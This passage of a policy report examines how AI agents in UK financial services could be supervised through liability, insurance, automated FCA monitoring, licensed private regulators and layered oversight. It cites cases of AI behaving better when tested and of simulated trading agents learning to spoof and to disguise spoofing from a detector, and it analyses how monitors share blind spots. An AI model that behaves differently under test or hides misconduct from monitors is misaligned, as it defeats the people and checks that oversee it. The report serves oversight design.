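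The EU AI Act, by contrast, mostly prescribes procedures. Reed and colleagues complain that a regulator can confirm that a company tested its system and filed the documents without learning whether the system is safe. An outcome duty avoids this problem but requires the authority to measure the outcome. That is fairly easy for refunds but hard for pension advice, where a mistake may take decades to show. Mills warns that when an agent makes thousands of small decisions for a customer, harm may occur before the customer notices.

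The authority also has to decide how good an agent must be. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". But an agent can meet this standard on average and still treat one group badly, because it may make the same mistake with every customer of a certain kind, whereas a hundred clerks make different mistakes. The standard should therefore cover the worst-affected group of customers as well as the average.

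### How absolute duties soften

Under an outcome duty, the reason for a failure formally does not matter, but Reed and colleagues explain why it does in practice. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed it need only prevent a recurrence. The guidance mostly tells companies to identify risks, add safeguards, monitor the results and correct faults. Since no such system prevents every failure, regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The duty therefore becomes one of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

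Some softening is sensible, since heavy penalties for bad luck can make companies too cautious, as in the lending example of Gillis and colleagues. But softening brings back the problem outcome duties were meant to avoid. To decide whether a company was diligent, the authority has to judge whether it tested the agent properly after its supplier changed the model, which requires understanding the change.

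Guidance can also fall behind the technology. Reed and colleagues note that the AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, covers only systems that predate generative AI. Companies may be reluctant to pay for safeguards that the regulator might later consider inadequate.

### When ignorance is cheaper

Liability can also discourage a company from monitoring its agent. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the company, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know about a fault.

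Suppose an agent has been breaking data protection law and the fine would be €1 million. If the company does not investigate, there is a 20% chance that somebody else will discover the breach, so the expected fine is €200,000. If it investigates, it will find the breach and have to report it. Judging by fines alone, the company will investigate only if the fine for a breach it reports itself is below €200,000, which means a discount of more than 80%.

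The Information Commissioner's Office takes self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond, but one authority's discount may not be enough. According to Reed and colleagues, bias that a bank finds through monitoring required by the FCA could also be evidence of breaches of the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Authorities could agree on a joint discount, or they could fine companies for failing to monitor, so that staying ignorant also carries a penalty. A company that finds a fault early also loses fewer customers and pays less compensation, benefits that the calculation leaves out.

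### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm without the authority having to specify how. Suppose a serious failure of the retailer's agent would cost customers €1 million, and a safeguard that costs €50,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such a failure from 10% to 2%. The safeguard prevents €80,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Whether the retailer buys it depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for:

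| The retailer's position | What it saves each year by having the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full €1 million | €80,000 | Yes |
| It has only €300,000 and no insurance | €24,000 | No |
| It has only €300,000 but must insure the full €1 million | €80,000, through a lower premium | Yes |

The last row assumes that the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims, €100,000 without the safeguard and €20,000 with it. The insurer must therefore know whether the safeguard works and still works after an update. It needs much the same evidence as an auditor, and could require policyholders to report material changes as a condition of cover.

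Insurance is less reliable when many customers depend on the same supplier. If 1,000 retailers rent the same agent and each pays a €20,000 premium, the insurer collects €20 million a year. One bad update from the supplier could cause failures at all of them and €1 billion in claims. An insurer that sees this risk will probably cap its cover, which again leaves small retailers with too little reason to buy the safeguard.

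Liability also works poorly when many people each lose a little. An agent that overcharges a million customers by €2 each takes €2 million, but hardly anyone will sue over €2, so an authority or a group action has to recover the money. And compensation cannot make a leaked medical history private again. When harm is irreversible, liability can supplement automatic limits but is a poor substitute for them.

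Some lawyers have considered making agents themselves liable. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that an agent that could be sued in its own name would need assets or insurance to meet claims. Without such a requirement, a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent that owns nothing.

### Automating the supervisor

The idea of supervising AI with AI is at least ten years old. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) argued that auditors and inspectors cannot, unassisted, keep up with programs that make many decisions, are hard to interpret and change as they learn. A self-driving car might pass its test and then learn from other cars to break the speed limit. The paper proposed "AI Guardians", programs that would oversee other programs. For example, one would travel with the car and monitor its driving, and another would query a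 bank's lending software to find out whether its programmers had intended it to discriminate.

A companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, compares a guardian to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects but very reliable. The comparison fits a guardian that enforces a speed limit better than one that examines a programmer's intentions, which would have to be much more sophisticated.

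Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gave a further reason to monitor systems in live use. A system may detect a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

Mills proposes something similar for the FCA under the name "agentic supervisory model". At present, firms work out what the rules require, gather evidence and send in reports, which supervisors read. Under the proposal, the FCA's own agents would sort the reports, test the evidence, draft requests for more information and compare results across firms in near real time. They could detect, for example, that complaints were rising at several banks that used the same model, a pattern no single bank could see.

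Mills describes five levels of autonomy and recommends that the FCA stop at the fourth, where software prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the fifth, the software would act by itself within agreed limits.

### From data to intervention

Automated supervision has five steps, and in Britain they are at different stages:

| Step | Position in 2026 | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
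| Data feed | Working for share trades, which investment firms must report by the end of the next working day. Continuous data on customers' outcomes is a proposal. | Firms keep records in different formats, and some are incomplete |
| Analysis | The FCA monitors markets with software and is exploring AI agents | Someone has to define what a suspicious pattern looks like |
| Alert | The FCA plans to use generative AI to sort information from firms | False alarms |
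| Human decision | Supervisors decide, and Mills wants this to continue | Investigation and judgement |
| Intervention | The FCA has legal powers to restrict a firm's business | Notices, reasons and appeals |

PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in June the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, described agentic AI as a possible "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it would draw on a billion rows of data a day. He said the FCA was "exploring" this, so his remarks are not yet evidence that such agents work. The broader model is only a recommendation, and the decision rests with the FCA's board and executives. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA indicated at the review's launch that it expects to move in that direction.

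The FCA's growing workload gives it a reason to automate supervision. It already regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, and PYMNTS reports that it is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules.

Faster software will not help much if the human steps stay slow. Suppose a firm's faulty agent takes 10 actions a second. The data reach the authority after a day, software analyses them in a minute, the alert waits three days for a supervisor, and the investigation and approval take another ten days. By then the agent has taken about 12.1 million more actions. A live data feed would shorten the delay by one day and reduce that number to 11.2 million. Cutting the wait, investigation and approval to one day in total would reduce it to 1.7 million, even without a live feed.

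More monitoring can lengthen the wait, because it produces more alerts. If the software checked 35,500 firms every day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, supervisors would get about 36 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at half a day each would occupy 18 people full time. The authority could start with the largest risks, as Mills recommends, and use the agents to gather evidence before a supervisor opens the case.

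Punishment takes longer still. Regulators fined Citigroup about two years after the $444 billion order. That delay may be acceptable for a penalty, which has to be fair and should deter other firms, but it is too slow to stop a fault.

### Licensing private regulators

A government might also lack the expertise to supervise AI at all, however much software it buys. Hadfield's answer is a regulatory market, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would have four steps:

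1. The government sets an outcome, for example that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which designs its own tests and technical requirements.
3. Every AI company must sign up with one of these regulators and meet its requirements.
4. The government checks whether each regulator's methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or withdraws its licence if they do not.

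The private regulators would have more power than the outside auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose, because they would write the requirements as well as check compliance. The main argument for the scheme is that a government can count accidents without knowing the best way to test a car. Private regulators could raise money, hire scarce specialists and change a test as soon as it went out of date. Competition would reward the regulators that achieved the outcome at the lowest cost to their clients.

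Hadfield's closest precedent is FINRA, a private body that regulates US brokers. It writes rules, fines firms that break them and can expel them from the business, but the SEC must approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC does not judge it by outcomes. Its record shows that a government can delegate regulation, but not that competing regulators would regulate well.

An AI company could choose the most lenient regulator, as X hired a new auditor after a critical report. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to attract clients, but replies that any regulator missing the government's targets would lose its licence and all its business.

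The strength of that threat depends on the chance of being caught. If leniency earns a regulator an extra €5 million a year and its licence is worth €50 million, leniency is profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 10%. The government would probably notice a rise in car accidents. Hadfield also gives the example of AI that could help terrorists build a biological weapon. The government is much less likely to notice that a regulator has been too lenient there, because a lax regulator could have a perfect record until the first attack.

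The government may also hesitate to withdraw a regulator's licence if hundreds of companies would then need a new regulator at once. Hadfield proposes conflict-of-interest rules and making companies' data portable so that they can switch regulators easily. She acknowledges that the scheme depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the regulators. The scheme is therefore most promising where harm is frequent and easy to count.

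### Four layers for financial markets

Instead of choosing between the firm and the authority as supervisor, financial markets could have software at both. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers:

| Layer | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Beside each model | The firm | Blocks or slows a misbehaving model within milliseconds |
| Across the firm | The firm | Combines data from all its models and enforces its policies |
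| Across the market | The regulator | Looks for patterns that involve several firms |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Checks the other layers |

The case for several layers of supervision is that each detects something the others cannot. In a spoofing scheme, one trading agent might place the false buy orders while another sells the shares. If both agents belong to the same firm, only that firm's second layer can link the orders to the sales, and if they belong to different firms, only the regulator can.

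Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with earlier simulations of spoofing. In one, a trading agent trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof. Byrd later trained such an agent with feedback that discouraged actions resembling known spoofing, and it spoofed significantly less. In another simulation, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as honest trading, until researchers trained it against a second model that tried to detect the spoofing. The first model eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection.

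These experiments support the first layer. The paper describes how similar detectors could work across a firm or a market, but it does not test them there, and nobody tested the four layers together. In the third layer, firms would send the regulator anonymous, aggregated data to protect their secrets, but proving that two agents are spoofing together requires their individual orders. The regulator could use the aggregated data to raise an alert and then demand those orders, but this would add another delay.

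### Shared blind spots

A second supervisor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose agents commit 1,000 serious breaches, and the firms' checks and the authority's software each miss 10% of them. Only 10 breaches escape both if the two fail independently, but 100 escape if both rely on the same language model and miss the same cases.

Even very different checkers can miss the same things. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, adding human testers to the automatic check raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If the two had failed independently, the gain would have been about 1.5 points, so the commands that the software missed were also harder than average for people to catch.

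A shared supplier creates further problems. One update could make a firm's sales agent more likely to exaggerate and the authority's model more tolerant of exaggeration, so neither would flag it. An outage could disable both on the same day. A firm that knows which model the authority uses could also test draft reports on a copy of that model until one passed.

Firms' agents may also fail together. Both Mills and Reed et al. warn of herding, in which agents built on similar models react to news in the same way, for example by all selling at once. Mills wants the FCA to map which firms depend on which suppliers and to stress-test how their systems behave together. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in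 scenario tests.

Kurshan and colleagues recommend that supervisors use varied and redundant components from different vendors and with different degrees of autonomy. Buying from two vendors may not be enough, because models trained on similar data can miss the same problems. The authority could also keep some checks that use no language model, such as a comparison of complaint rates, and have people review a random sample of cases.

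### Testing the authority's software

Mills says the FCA's own AI should meet the standards the FCA sets for firms, including that people can explain, audit and oversee it. But the FCA would be judging its own work. New York's experience with hiring audits is a warning, since the State Comptroller found many potential violations that the city's own department had missed.

An outside body could test an automated supervisor in a similar way. It could insert invented cases with known violations into the data feed and count how many the software flags. It could also have experts examine a random sample of the cases the software passed. If all 300 cases in a sample were clean, violations could still make up as much as 1% of passed cases, by the rule of three. The outside body would need to repeat the tests after each software update and keep the test cases secret from both the authority and its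 supplier.

### Intervening at machine speed

An authority could remove the slowest step by letting software intervene. In one scheme Hadfield describes, companies would have to register AI agents, and anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, so suspending the registration would work as an off-switch. Kurshan and colleagues would let regulators send compulsory changes, such as a new limit on bias, directly to firms' systems.

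Both powers would be fast, and a mistake would spread just as quickly. If software with the 0.1% false-alarm rate above could suspend firms, it would wrongly suspend about 36 a day, and their customers might be unable to make payments. Automated accusations can do serious damage when the people affected cannot easily challenge them, as happened with the Dutch tax authority's scoring system.

Due process normally means that a firm learns what it is accused of, can respond, and can appeal to someone independent. In urgent cases, the law already lets a regulator act first and complete some of these steps afterwards. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can restrict a firm's business with immediate effect if it reasonably considers this necessary. It must give its reasons and let the firm respond, and the firm can take the case to a tribunal. However, a person at the FCA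 currently decides whether a case is urgent.

Software could make a small part of that decision if the authority set the conditions beforehand. Stock exchanges already do this when they pause trading after a large price move, under rules that traders know in advance. A financial authority could publish a rule that caps an agent's new transactions for an hour if its error rate passes a set limit. The cap would end automatically unless a supervisor extended it, and the firm would immediately receive the data and the version of the rule behind the decision. If the alarm is false, an hour's cap does far less damage than a suspension, and it gives a supervisor time to review the case. If the authority wanted to close or fine the firm, a person would still have to hear the firm's side first.
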